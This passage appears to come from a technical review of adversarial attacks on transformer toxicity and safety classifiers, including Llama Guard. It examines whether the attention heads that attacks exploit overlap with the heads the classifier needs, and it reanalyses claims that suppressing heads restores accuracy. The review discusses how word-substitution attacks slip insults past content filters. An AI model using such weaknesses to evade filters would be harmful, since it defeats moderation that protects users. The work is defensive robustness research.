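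If the two rankings were unrelated, the chance of the same head topping both would be 1 in 144 for one Jigsaw classifier and 1 in 20,736 for both. Any two of the four BERT and RoBERTa runs could have produced this result, which raises the chance to only about 1 in 3,500. The rankings are clearly related on Jigsaw, but this doesn't show why. In the earlier toy classifier, one head added the same amount to every score, and zero ablation put it at the top of both lists even though the attacker never touched it.

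The ToxiGen result provides almost no evidence that the two sets are separate, although Furniturewala and Zubiaga call them "largely disjoint" there. In both models, the most crucial head is not among the five most vulnerable, but a head picked at random would also fall outside those five 97% of the time.

### Using all the heads

A rank correlation avoids having to choose $k$. Rank the heads once by clean loss change, largest first, and once by adversarial loss change, most negative first. If $d_h$ is the difference between the two ranks of head $h$, Spearman's correlation is

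$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_h d_h^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The rank correlation is 1 if the two orders of heads are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For unrelated orders, about 95% of values fall within 0.16 of zero with 144 heads and within 0.06 with 1,024 heads.

The rank correlation weights all heads equally, but most heads have effects close to zero, so much of the ranking is noise. In a 144-head model, a single head that tops both lists adds only about 0.02 to the correlation, so if the other 143 heads were unrelated, the correlation would miss the shared head in the Jigsaw classifiers. The correlation can also be negative when some heads overlap, because removing heads that help on every input raises both losses.

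A scatter plot shows more than either number. The horizontal axis is the clean loss change, the vertical axis is the adversarial loss change, and each point is one head. Heads that are both crucial and vulnerable appear at the lower right, such as L9H5 in the BERT Jigsaw classifier (+0.132, −0.562) and L6H1 in the RoBERTa Jigsaw classifier (+0.178, −0.721). Heads that only the attack exploits appear near the vertical axis, below zero. Heads at the lower left make the classifier worse on both clean and adversarial inputs.

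The plot also shows that comparing only the top heads reveals little about whether the two sets overlap. L9H5 is also the most vulnerable head in the BERT ToxiGen classifier, at −0.069. Its clean loss change there is at most +0.020, the value for the most crucial head. L9H5 could be the second most crucial head, and the two sets would still appear separate if only the top head in each were compared.

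### Adding up the heads' votes

A simple sum shows how one head can belong to both sets. Define the margin as the score of the correct label minus the score of the wrong one, so the classifier is right when the margin is positive. If each head contributes $c_h$ to the margin on a clean input and $c'_h$ on the attacked version, then

$$m=\sum_h c_h,\qquad m'=\sum_h c'_h$$

Removing head $h$ changes the first margin by $-c_h$ and the second by $-c'_h$. Take a classifier with three heads, a clean margin of 3.0 and an attacked margin of −1.3:

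| Head | Contribution, clean | Contribution, attacked | Clean margin without it | Attacked margin without it | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2.0 | −1.5 | 1.0 | +0.2 | both |
| B | +0.1 | −0.8 | 2.9 | −0.5 | vulnerable only |
| C | +0.9 | +1.0 | 2.1 | −2.3 | crucial only |

Removing A corrects the label of the attacked input and leaves the clean input correctly classified. A is still crucial, because it supplied two thirds of the clean margin, and a harder clean input with a margin of 1.5 might be misclassified without it. If the classifier converts the margin $m$ to a probability with $1/(1+e^{-m})$, removing A raises the clean loss by 0.26 and lowers the adversarial loss by 0.94. Removing B lowers the adversarial loss by 0.57 but doesn't correct the label.

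A head is vulnerable in this sum only if the attack makes its contribution negative. If the attack had instead silenced A, taking its contribution from +2.0 to 0, removing A would not change the result on the attacked input. An attacker could therefore cause a wrong answer by silencing a crucial head, if the rest of the model favors that answer, and the head would still not count as vulnerable.

The sum is valid only if removing one head leaves the others' contributions unchanged. But later layers respond to the removal, and this self-repair can hide a large contribution. In the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs, and the margin fell sharply. Removing other sets of three heads that disturbed the output by a similar amount did not trigger the same backup heads. The error in the sum therefore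 depends on which heads are removed, so no single correction factor would fix it.

In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) calculated contributions of this kind in a real classifier, a version of DeBERTa (a relative of BERT) that labels prompts as benign or as injections (attempts to hijack a language model). They used logit attribution on the difference between the two labels' scores, then weighted each head's result by the head's share of its layer's output and by the layer's share of the total.

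One head, L11H6, contributed strongly to both right and wrong answers. It had the strongest average push towards "injection" on false alarms, at 0.13, and was joint first on injections that the classifier caught, at 0.03. It also had the strongest average push towards "benign" on injections that the classifier missed. Removing the six leading heads for caught injections made the classifier miss 257 of them, out of about 10,000 injections in the data, and correctly label 50 more benign inputs.

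Bouger and colleagues studied the classifier's ordinary mistakes, on prompts that nobody had optimised against it, and their scores cover only direct effects. Still, correct and mistaken "benign" classifications seem to come from largely the same heads, such as head A.

### Useful features that an attacker can flip

The best-known argument for expecting overlap comes from image classification. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that classifiers are easy to fool because they rely on patterns that really predict the label but that an attacker can easily change.

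They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of zero. With labels $y$ of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[y\cdot f(x)\right]\geq\rho$$

for some positive $\rho$, which means that it tends to have the same sign as the label. It is robustly useful if this still holds after the worst change $\delta$ that the attacker may make:

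$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right]\geq\gamma$$

for some positive $\gamma$. A useful, non-robust feature passes the first test, but the attacker can make its average agreement with the label negative. In text, an example might be a word that mostly appears in civil comments. It is a good hint on ordinary data, and anyone can add it to an insult.

Ilyas and colleagues treat a classifier as a weighted sum of features, much like the margin sum. A useful, non-robust feature contributes positively on clean inputs and negatively under attack, which makes head A both crucial and vulnerable. Ordinary training rewards any feature that predicts the label, including non-robust ones. If some heads carry these features, those heads should appear in both sets.

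Their main experiment tested whether the changes an attacker makes contain information useful for classifying clean images. They took the training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and altered each one very slightly so that a trained network assigned it to a different class. They labelled each image with that new class, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "cat", and every label looked wrong to a person. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

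| Labels in training | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by a rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, so the networks could reach 63.3% only if the tiny alterations contained patterns that also predict the label in ordinary photographs. The fixed rule is a harder test. It might label every dog a "cat", for example, so a network that learned the visible shapes would get ordinary photographs wrong. The networks still scored well above chance under this rule.

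This is good evidence that attacks on these networks exploit useful features. It is weaker evidence about attention heads, because the networks had none and a feature here is a function of the whole input. Ilyas and colleagues also accept that other weaknesses exist. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that do not use such features and from which a new network cannot learn the task.

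Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call Nakkiran's kind of example an adversarial bug, meaning a blind spot of one trained network. To tell the two kinds apart, they train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting point. If the alteration also changes these networks' predictions, it probably involves features that any network would learn from the data. If it changes only the attacked network's prediction, the example is a bug.

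They repeated the relabelling experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with the original 63.3% and 43.7%. When they built altered images that did not fool the other four networks, the results fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about chance level. After a small random crop, rotation or colour change, about 86% of these bugs were classified correctly again, whereas 95% of ordinary adversarial examples were still misclassified.

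A bug doesn't need a head that is useful on clean inputs, so it could produce heads like B. Crawford and colleagues also found that sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours networks whose loss changes little when their weights change, removes many of the bugs. On CIFAR-10, the average size of alteration needed to change a useful feature stayed at 0.38 with this method, while training on adversarial examples raised it to 1.61. At least in these networks, developers can treat the bugs without affecting how easily an attacker can change useful features.

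### The argument from redundancy

One reason to expect separate sets is that a model can lose any one of many heads without much harm. Kadem and Zheng review an experiment on a model with 48 heads, only 17 of which caused a substantial drop in performance when removed individually. If an attacker exploited heads at random in that model, about two thirds of the vulnerable heads would not be crucial.

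There is also a reason to expect the two sets to overlap less than they would by chance. Training keeps correcting a crucial head because its mistakes on ordinary data raise the loss. A head that rarely affects the answer gets little correction, so training does little to stop it from responding badly to strange inputs, and an attacker who searches through such inputs may find one that triggers it. An operator could then switch the head off with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary data.

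This argument works only for some spare heads. A head can be spare because it is usually inactive, like B, or because later layers don't use its output. An attacker can exploit a head that is usually inactive, but gains nothing by changing one whose output isn't used. Counting spare heads doesn't distinguish between the two kinds.

Redundancy can also make overlapping sets look separate. If two heads detect insults in the same way, removing one at a time may make neither look crucial. But if an attack misleads both, removing either one may still lower the loss on attacked inputs, so both look vulnerable. Both heads would then be classed as vulnerable but unnecessary, even though the classifier needs at least one of them. Checking for this requires removing both together on clean inputs.

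A different objection is that robust and fragile features may not be separable. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes fragile features that are accidents of the dataset from those entangled with robust features, which respond to small patterns that look meaningless in isolation but are part of something meaningful. A head that detects a robust sign of an insult might therefore also respond to fragile details of the same phrase.

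Crawford and colleagues found support for entanglement when they repeated another of Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. They constructed training images meant to contain only robust features and trained an ordinary network on them. Its accuracy was 84.5% on clean images and 42.2% under a weak attack. Under a stronger attack its accuracy fell to 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained on adversarial examples. Most of the successful attacks also changed the comparison networks' predictions, so the new network had apparently learned fragile features from images meant to exclude them.

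### Features that share space

Since 2025, several researchers have looked for the cause of adversarial examples in superposition. This is the way a network stores more features than its vectors have dimensions. It can do so because only a few features are active on any one input, but the directions that represent them can't all be at right angles. If feature $i$ is active with strength $a_i$ and points in direction $v_i$, then reading off feature $j$ gives

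$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

where $h$ is the network's internal vector and each $v_j$ has length 1. The sum is interference. It is usually small, but an attacker can make many small terms point the same way. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with "harmless" by 0.1, activating each at a strength of 0.2 adds 1.0 to the reading for "harmless".

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. They then used a second network to split the activations of ResNet18, an image classifier, into features and counted how many were active. In ResNet18's last stage, ordinary images activated 126 features on average, images altered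 by a one-step attack activated 128, and images altered by a repeated gradient attack activated 351.

Gorton and Lewis suggest that this also explains the relabelling experiment, because the alterations activate interfering combinations of mechanisms that are useful on other images. In a transformer, superposition could make heads vulnerable whether or not they are crucial. The heads that carry the extra features may do little for the clean input, so they would be vulnerable but not crucial. A crucial head that reads the corrupted total may then write the wrong answer, which would make it vulnerable too.

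Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea in image transformers by narrowing the last vector before the output. When that vector had two dimensions for ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the classes it didn't target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. In a synthetic task where every class had its own dimension, 1,000 attempted attacks produced no adversarial examples.

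Stevinson and colleagues conclude that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on its angle to the directions that matter for the decision. If so, whether the head carrying that feature is vulnerable depends on the trained model as well as the task. They claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and they expect other causes to dominate in some networks.

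*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) connects superposition to the useful, fragile features. Elimadi gave a small network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Training on adversarial examples made it drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four settings, while ordinary training kept all 100 at two of them. This result fits the theory, but the design made it likely because the strong features were 30 times as large as the weak ones. An error of the same relative size therefore adds 900 times as much to the loss on a strong feature, so keeping the weak features had little benefit once an attacker could disturb them.

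All this work concerns features, which don't match up one-to-one with heads. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a trained replacement for attention layers, made of thousands of tiny heads that each write in a single direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 of them replaced the 12 heads in each layer. About 25% of the tiny heads were spread over several of the original heads. One of them, which predicts "you" when the same phrase appeared earlier in the text, came almost equally from two heads in layer 5. The paper also points to ordinary heads with several jobs, such as one kind that continues sequences like "Monday, Tuesday" and also helps to form acronyms.

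A head can therefore be both crucial and vulnerable without any one feature being both. Head A's contributions of +2.0 and −1.5 could come from two units, one that adds 2.0 on both inputs and another that adds nothing on the clean input and −3.5 on the attacked one. Removing only the second unit would keep the clean margin at 3.0 and raise the attacked margin to 2.2, which is much better than removing the whole head.

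Conversely, if a fragile feature is spread over two heads, one might look crucial and the other vulnerable, even though the attacker is exploiting the same feature that the classifier needs. Overlap between heads is therefore an unreliable guide to overlap between features, and results from He and colleagues suggest that both kinds of mismatch are possible.

### What "disjoint" depends on

In the three-head example, A ranks first on both lists, so the lists are identical if each has one head. With two heads each, the crucial list is A and C and the vulnerable list is A and B, so they share half their members. In larger models, finding no overlap is more informative when the lists are longer, but longer lists also include heads whose rank is mostly noise. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used 500 clean examples for Llama Guard, and removing the tenth head on its crucial list lowered accuracy by 0.2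 percentage points, or one example, so a different 500 might well have given a different tenth head.

The thresholds used to define the two sets can determine whether they overlap. Suppose a head is crucial if removing it lowers accuracy by at least one point. Removing the top head lowers accuracy by 0.55 points in one ToxiGen classifier and 0.54 in the other, so if no lower-ranked head has a larger effect, these classifiers have no crucial heads and there can be no overlap. Four of the ten heads on Llama Guard's crucial list meet the same threshold. A loose threshold can instead produce overlap by chance. If any fall in adversarial loss makes a head vulnerable, and half of all heads show a small fall by chance, a crucial head unrelated to the attack still has a 50% chance of being in both sets.

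The attack affects the overlap at least as much. Suppose a second attack on the three-head classifier changes the contributions to +0.5 for A, −2.0 for B and +0.2 for C. The attacked margin is again −1.3, but now only B is vulnerable. Removing B repairs the error, while removing A makes it worse. The classifier and its crucial heads haven't changed, but the two sets no longer overlap.

Measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest that attack strength could have this effect in practice. They attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network while limiting how much each pixel's value could change on a scale of 0 to 255, and counted the successful examples that barely changed the comparison networks' outputs.

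| Largest change per pixel | Share of successful attacks that look like bugs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% |
| 3 | 39.6% |
| 5 | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.2% |

Weak attacks mostly exploited blind spots specific to one network, while strong ones almost always changed features that the other networks used too. If heads follow the same pattern, a weak attack should produce more heads like B and a strong one more heads like A. Word substitution has no equivalent of a one-step change to a pixel, so it is hard to tell how weak or strong the attack on the toxicity classifiers was. The closest evidence comes from a test by Shen and colleagues, where only some of the texts that fooled one model also fooled a second. This suggests a mixture of shared weaknesses and blind spots, and therefore of heads like A and heads like B.

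## Does the recovered accuracy show that the attack was blocked?

For the Jigsaw classifiers, the recovered accuracy mostly does not show that the attack was blocked. Zeroing one head, L6H1, in the RoBERTa classifier raised its accuracy on adversarial examples by 70.4 percentage points, the largest recovery that Furniturewala and Zubiaga report for a single head. But nearly all the comments it corrected were probably harmless ones that the attack had made look toxic. The classifier still missed insults that the attack had disguised. On ToxiGen, suppressing heads corrected comments of both kinds, but it is unclear whether this undid the attack or just disturbed the classifier.

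### Accuracy that starts at zero

Furniturewala and Zubiaga measured recovery only on comments that had been attacked successfully, so the intact BERT and RoBERTa classifiers got almost none of them right (between 0.08% and 0.16% in tests on comments they had not used to choose the heads). Accuracy could hardly fall further, which statisticians call a floor effect, so almost any change to the model that affects its output will look helpful.

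Suppose that every attacked comment has a margin of −0.5 (the score of the right label minus the score of the wrong one) and every ordinary comment has a margin of +3. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each margin corrects 31% of the attacked comments and causes errors on 0.1% of the ordinary ones. Judged by accuracy alone, the noise looks like a defence, even though it has no connection with the attack.

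The trick works because the attacked comments lie closer to the boundary than the ordinary ones, and real attacks tend to produce this pattern too. *ADDMU* (2022), a paper on detecting adversarial text, notes that the usual attacks stop as soon as the label flips, which probably leaves most of their examples just past the boundary. When the search instead continued until the model was confident in the wrong label, two leading detection methods did worse than guessing, because they had been detecting closeness to the boundary. The examples from the longer search preserved the original meaning about as well, so they would also make a harder and fairer test for suppression.

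Llama Guard 2 is a partial exception, because at least some of its errors on attacked ToxiGen statements were confident. Zeroing its most vulnerable head, L1H29, lowered the average loss on these statements by 2.76. Loss can't be negative, so the average was at least 2.76 beforehand, whereas a statement just past the boundary has a loss of about 0.69. The equivalent drops in the Jigsaw classifiers, 0.56 for BERT and 0.72 for RoBERTa, are small enough to be consistent with comments near the boundary.

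Furniturewala and Zubiaga did test whether the heads they chose only suited the comments used to choose them. They ranked the heads on one half of the attacked comments and tested them on the other half, and the recovery changed by about one point at most. The recovery is therefore unlikely to be the result of lucky selection. The floor effect remains, because accuracy on the second half also started near zero.

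### Controls for a disturbed classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga report no comparison with randomly chosen heads, added noise or a shifted decision threshold. These controls could show whether accuracy recovered because the attack was blocked or because the classifier was disturbed.

Their search supplies part of the first control, since they ablated every head one at a time. In Llama Guard, ablating the tenth most vulnerable head by loss lowered accuracy by 0.3 points, so ablating an arbitrary head is evidently not enough to recover the accuracy. But most heads barely affect the output, and a fair comparison needs ablations that change it as much as ablating the chosen head does. Gong and colleagues used such matched ablations in GPT-2 Small. Adding noise of the same size where the head writes its output would serve a similar purpose.

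In Llama Guard, removing any one of the five most vulnerable heads recovered between 20 and 37 points of accuracy, but removing all five together recovered only 40. If the individual removals corrected statements independently of one another, removing all five would have corrected about 82% of them, so the removals must mostly correct the same statements. Perhaps the attack depends on these heads acting in sequence. Or perhaps about 40% of the attacked statements are easy to correct by any change to the model, in which case the recovery wouldn't show that the attack was blocked. Matched random removals would help distinguish these explanations, because under the second they should correct those statements too.

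Another useful control would be the comments that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, where accuracy also starts at zero. If suppressing the head corrects as large a share of these as of the attacked comments, the head is a general source of error and has no special role in the attack.

The threshold control is the most important one for toxicity. Raising the classifier's threshold from the usual 0.5 to 0.8 changes some "toxic" labels to "non-toxic" and never does the reverse. On a set of comments that all start out misclassified, this corrects some harmless comments but no insults. An operator can raise the threshold without access to the model's internals. Suppressing heads is more useful than that only if it corrects some comments of both kinds, or corrects the harmless ones while missing fewer insults.

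### Which comments came back

Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not run the threshold control, but they ran another test that comes close to answering it. They removed the two most vulnerable heads from each classifier and varied the share of toxic comments in the test set from 10% to 90%. The recoveries on Jigsaw, in points, were:

| Toxic share of attacked comments | BERT | RoBERTa | A classifier that always answers "non-toxic" |
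|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66.5 | 87.1 | 90 |
| 30% | 51.3 | 67.6 | 70 |
| 50% | 36.4 | 48.6 | 50 |
| 70% | 22.3 | 29.6 | 30 |
| 90% | 7.3 | 9.9 | 10 |

The last column, which is not from the study, shows the accuracy of a classifier that labels every comment harmless, and so gets every harmless comment right and every insult wrong. RoBERTa with two heads removed is within three points of that accuracy in every row.

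Furniturewala and Zubiaga do not report separate recoveries for toxic and non-toxic comments, but simple arithmetic can extract them from the overall figures. If a share $r$ of the test set is toxic, the overall gain is

$$G(r)=r\,g_{\text{tox}}+(1-r)\,g_{\text{non}}$$

where $g_{\text{tox}}$ and $g_{\text{non}}$ are the gains on toxic and non-toxic comments. Two values of $r$ are enough to solve for both. With the results at 10% and 90%,

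$$g_{\text{non}}=\frac{0.9\,G(0.1)-0.1\,G(0.9)}{0.8},\qquad g_{\text{tox}}=\frac{0.9\,G(0.9)-0.1\,G(0.1)}{0.8}$$

For BERT on Jigsaw, $G(0.1)$ is 66.51 and $G(0.9)$ is 7.28, which gives 73.9 points for non-toxic comments and −0.1 for toxic ones. The same calculation works for accuracy on clean comments, where suppression usually has a cost:

| Classifier | Attacked, toxic | Attacked, non-toxic | Clean, toxic | Clean, non-toxic |
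|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | −0.1 | +73.9 | −20.8 | +1.3 |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | +0.3 | +96.7 | −41.3 | +2.7 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | +13.5 | +33.7 | −2.1 | +0.9 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | +39.7 | +25.9 | +1.5 | −2.8 |

The calculation did not use the results at 30%, 50% and 70%, so they provide a test of the formula. It predicts all 24 of these results, across the four classifiers and both kinds of input, to within about half a point. For BERT on Jigsaw at 50%, for example, it predicts a recovery of 36.9 points, and the reported figure is 36.4.

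The held-out tests give a further check on the estimates. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that about 45% of the successful attacks on the RoBERTa ToxiGen classifier used toxic text. With that share, the estimates imply that removing two heads recovers 32.1 points of accuracy, which is close to the 32.0% measured on the held-out half. The estimates fit RoBERTa on Jigsaw less well. Its held-out accuracy with two heads removed was 75.1%, which would require about 22% of the attacked comments to be toxic, but the reported shares for the unbalanced sets of attacks are 7.9% and 11%. The gain of 97 points may therefore be too high for the attacked comments as a whole.

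The pattern on Jigsaw is still very lopsided, because suppression mainly makes both classifiers label more comments "non-toxic". It would probably clear a complaint that was flagged after "the USA" became "the us", but it would still let through the insult about "imbeciles" after "terms" replaced "observations". An operator trying to stop people from evading the filter gains essentially nothing on the attacked comments, and the filter also misses many ordinary insults that it used to catch.

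Rescuing harmless comments has some value, because wrongly removing them does harm. But this is the only kind of recovery that raising the threshold could also provide. An operator could raise the threshold until the intact RoBERTa classifier accepts the same share of attacked harmless comments, then count the ordinary insults it misses. If accuracy on those insults falls by less than 41 points, raising the threshold is the better defence.

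The ToxiGen results are more encouraging because suppression recovered comments of both kinds in both classifiers, which no single threshold could do. For RoBERTa, it recovered about 40% of the disguised toxic statements with almost no loss of accuracy on clean text. Random noise could still produce similar results, since it pushes some comments back over the boundary in each direction. All four ToxiGen recovery rates are below 50%, which is roughly the most that noise with no preferred direction could achieve on comments just past the boundary. The lack of a noise control therefore matters most for ToxiGen, where the suppression results look best.

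### Why the clean cost looks small

Furniturewala and Zubiaga report that removing one head lowers accuracy on clean inputs by at most 0.6 points. For Jigsaw, they measured this on a test set with the dataset's natural mix, in which 7.9% of comments are toxic. On a test set with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments, removing L9H5 from BERT or L6H1 from RoBERTa lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points.

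Both results are correct, and the class estimates explain the difference. On 10,000 ordinary comments, 790 of them toxic, the BERT classifier with two heads removed misses about 165 more toxic comments and wrongly flags about 123 fewer harmless ones. Total errors therefore rise by only about 41, or 0.4% of the comments. RoBERTa misses about 326 more toxic comments and wrongly flags about 251 fewer harmless ones, so its overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 points even though its accuracy on toxic comments falls by 41 points.

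Overall accuracy is a poor measure of what a filter loses with this class mix, because a classifier that never flagged anything would be 92.1% accurate. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also use overall accuracy to compare suppression with retraining, so those results need the same split by class.

### A detector for toxic comments

Furniturewala and Zubiaga noticed the conflict between the two losses in clean accuracy and ran the class-mix test to resolve it. They propose that the vulnerable heads are "selective toxic-class detectors", which contribute almost exclusively to predictions that a comment is toxic. If so, removing them should reduce clean accuracy more as the toxic share rises. The loss grew in three of the four classifiers. It shrank in the fourth, RoBERTa on ToxiGen, where they suggest that L6H1 pushes predictions toward the non-toxic label instead.

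The Jigsaw estimates fit this explanation well. Removing the heads lowers accuracy on toxic comments by 21 and 41 points and slightly raises it on non-toxic ones, as expected from disabling a toxicity detector. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also attribute the shrinking recovery on Jigsaw to having fewer non-toxic comments left to recover, which is consistent with no gain on toxic comments.

The evidence is much weaker for BERT on ToxiGen. The overall accuracy loss is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the losses on toxic and non-toxic comments, so apart from sampling error it must change linearly with the class mix. A steady rise across five test sets therefore shows only that the loss is larger on toxic comments, which would be true of half of all unrelated heads. The size of the difference between the two losses is more informative. It is 22 points for BERT on Jigsaw and 44 for RoBERTa,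 but only 3 for BERT on ToxiGen, which is too small to justify calling those heads toxicity detectors.

The detector explanation also changes what it means to call L9H5 or L6H1 vulnerable. An attack on a harmless comment may succeed by activating the detector, in which case removing the detector blocks the attack. But an attack on an insult has to keep the detector from activating or outweigh it, so removing the detector can't help. Alternatively, the head might resemble head A in the earlier toy classifier, which looked vulnerable under zero ablation although the attack never affected it. All the attacks in that example were on harmless comments, and it seems that about nine in ten of the successful attacks on BERT's Jigsaw classifier were too. Mean ablation would show whether L9H5 or L6H1 looks vulnerable for the same reason as head A.

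### Differences between demographic groups

Both versions of the study also break down the recovery by the group a comment mentions, and both conclude that vulnerability differs between groups. For the first version, Furniturewala and Zubiaga removed the most vulnerable head for each group. On ToxiGen, this recovered 51.35 points for statements about women and 29.83 for statements about Muslims. Most heads in layer 9 appeared vulnerable only for statements about Asian and Mexican people. On Jigsaw, L10H7 stood out for comments about bisexual people. Furniturewala and Zubiaga inferred that demographic bias is "structurally encoded" in the model. The revision covers 20 groups on Jigsaw and 13 on ToxiGen, and describes the differences as fairness gaps that researchers can trace to the model's internal mechanisms.

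Class balance could produce much of this pattern on Jigsaw even if no head responds to a particular group. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the version of the Jigsaw data that has identity labels. Of its 1.8 million comments, 8.0% are toxic, compared with 13.7% of those that mention women and 28.4% of those that mention gay or lesbian people. Because suppression on Jigsaw restores accuracy only on harmless comments, a group with a larger share of toxic comments will show a smaller recovery.

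*WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks that includes a version of the same data, gives toxic and non-toxic counts for eight groups. Combining those counts with the class estimates predicts how the groups should differ if suppression affects each class in the same way in every group:

| Group mentioned | Comments | Toxic share | Predicted recovery, BERT / RoBERTa | Predicted clean cost, BERT / RoBERTa |
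|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian | 13,361 | 9.4% | 67 / 88 | 0.8 / 1.4 |
| Female | 16,449 | 13.8% | 64 / 83 | 1.7 / 3.3 |
| Muslim | 6,982 | 23.3% | 57 / 74 | 3.8 / 7.5 |
| White | 7,969 | 28.2% | 53 / 70 | 4.9 / 9.7 |
| Black | 4,872 | 31.5% | 51 / 66 | 5.7 / 11.2 |

Class balance alone predicts that recovery will differ by 16 points for BERT and 21 for RoBERTa between comments that mention Christians and comments that mention Black people. This prediction also assumes that the attack succeeds equally often on toxic and non-toxic comments, which is probably not exactly true. Even so, a 20-point gap between two Jigsaw groups is weak evidence of a group-specific head.

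The last column points to a more practical fairness problem. The overall drop in clean accuracy is small, but it is averaged over a dataset in which most comments are harmless. Among comments that mention Black people, the same suppression would lower accuracy by roughly 6 points in BERT and 11 in RoBERTa, because nearly a third of those comments are toxic and the classifier would miss many more of the toxic ones.

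Class balance explains much less of the gap on ToxiGen, where the reported difference between posts about women and posts about Muslims is 21.5 points. *ModelCitizens* (2025) took posts from ToxiGen, added conversational context to many of them and had people relabel them. In the relabeled set, 38.5% of posts about women and 45.0% of posts about Muslims are toxic. With those shares, the class estimates for BERT predict that suppression would recover only 1.3 points more for women than for Muslims, and those for RoBERTa predict about 1 point less.

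The attacked statements may have had a different class balance. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) describes another toxicity dataset in which 75% of the examples about Black people are toxic and only 33% of those about Native Americans are. Even a difference that large would produce a gap of only 8.5 points under the BERT estimates. The first version's heads may have affected the two classes differently, so class balance could still explain the gap there, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

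Chance is a more plausible explanation when a group is small. A recovery of 51.35% requires a group of at least 37 comments (19 of 37), and 29.83% requires at least 181. If the groups were that small, the 21.5-point gap between women and Muslims would be about 2.4 standard errors, which is weak evidence of a real difference because these two groups were picked from 13 for differing so much. But the groups may well have been larger. The revision had 5,116 successful attacks on the BERT ToxiGen classifier, an average of nearly 400 per group, and with groups of that size the gap would be far too large to attribute to chance.

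Some Jigsaw groups were probably tiny. The revision had 5,026 successful attacks on the BERT Jigsaw classifier. Borkan and colleagues count 1,291 comments that mention heterosexual people and 2,499 that mention transgender people. If the attacked comments were a typical sample of the whole dataset, about 4 would mention heterosexual people and 7 would mention transgender people. If they all came from the 450,000 comments that raters checked for identities, those numbers would be about 14 and 28. Either way, both groups would have fewer than 30 examples unless Furniturewala and Zubiaga deliberately sampled more. With 30 examples, a 50% recovery has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

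Picking the best head for each group makes small groups look more vulnerable. Suppose each of 144 heads has a true rescue rate of 10% of a group's comments, and their results vary independently. The best head would appear to rescue about 27% of comments in a group of 30, but about 15% in a group of 300. Real heads overlap in the comments they rescue, which reduces this bias but doesn't remove it.

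The claims about individual heads face the same problem on a larger scale. Testing 144 heads against 20 Jigsaw groups and 13 ToxiGen groups takes 2,880 and 1,872 comparisons, or 4,752 in total. At the usual 5% threshold, about 240 of these would stand out by chance in a single type of model. The pairing of L10H7 with comments about bisexual people could easily be one of them. The layer 9 pattern is harder to dismiss because it involves most of the layer's heads and the same two groups. But those heads were all tested on the same statements, so a few unusual statements about Asian or Mexican people could affect all of their results.

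*WILDS* splits each of its eight identities by label and scores the resulting 16 groups separately, which would remove the class-balance problem here. Without this split, two groups could have equal accuracy even though the classifier wrongly flags harmless comments about one and misses abuse aimed at the other. Showing that a head is vulnerable for a particular group would require the recovery to differ between groups within the same label, and the difference to appear again on comments that weren't used to choose the head.

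## Can tests on clean inputs predict which heads fail under attack?

Tests on clean inputs can partly predict which heads fail under attack, but no single test has worked across models. Two heads that behave alike on clean inputs can behave very differently after a tiny change to the input. The most informative methods calculate what a head does across a region around each clean input. So far, researchers have applied them mainly to very small models, or to changes much smaller than replacing a word.

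### Bounding attention over every small change

An attack shows what happens only on the altered inputs that the attacker's program tried, while a bound covers every altered input within a set distance. Zhang and colleagues calculate such bounds for attention weights, allowing each number in each token's vector to change by at most $\epsilon$.

Take one token, and let $a_j$ be its score for token $j$ and $j^*$ the token it attends to most. The softmax keeps the scores in order, so the most-attended token changes only if another score overtakes $a_{j^*}$. Every allowed input has the form $x_0+\epsilon\alpha$, where $x_0$ is the clean input and each entry of $\alpha$ lies between −1 and 1. In BERT's first layer, queries and keys are linear in $\alpha$, so the gap between two scores is quadratic:

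$$a_j-a_{j^*}=c+b^{\top}\alpha+\alpha^{\top}H\alpha\;\le\;c+\sum_k|b_k|+\sum_k\max(0,H_{kk})+2\sum_{k<l}|H_{kl}|$$

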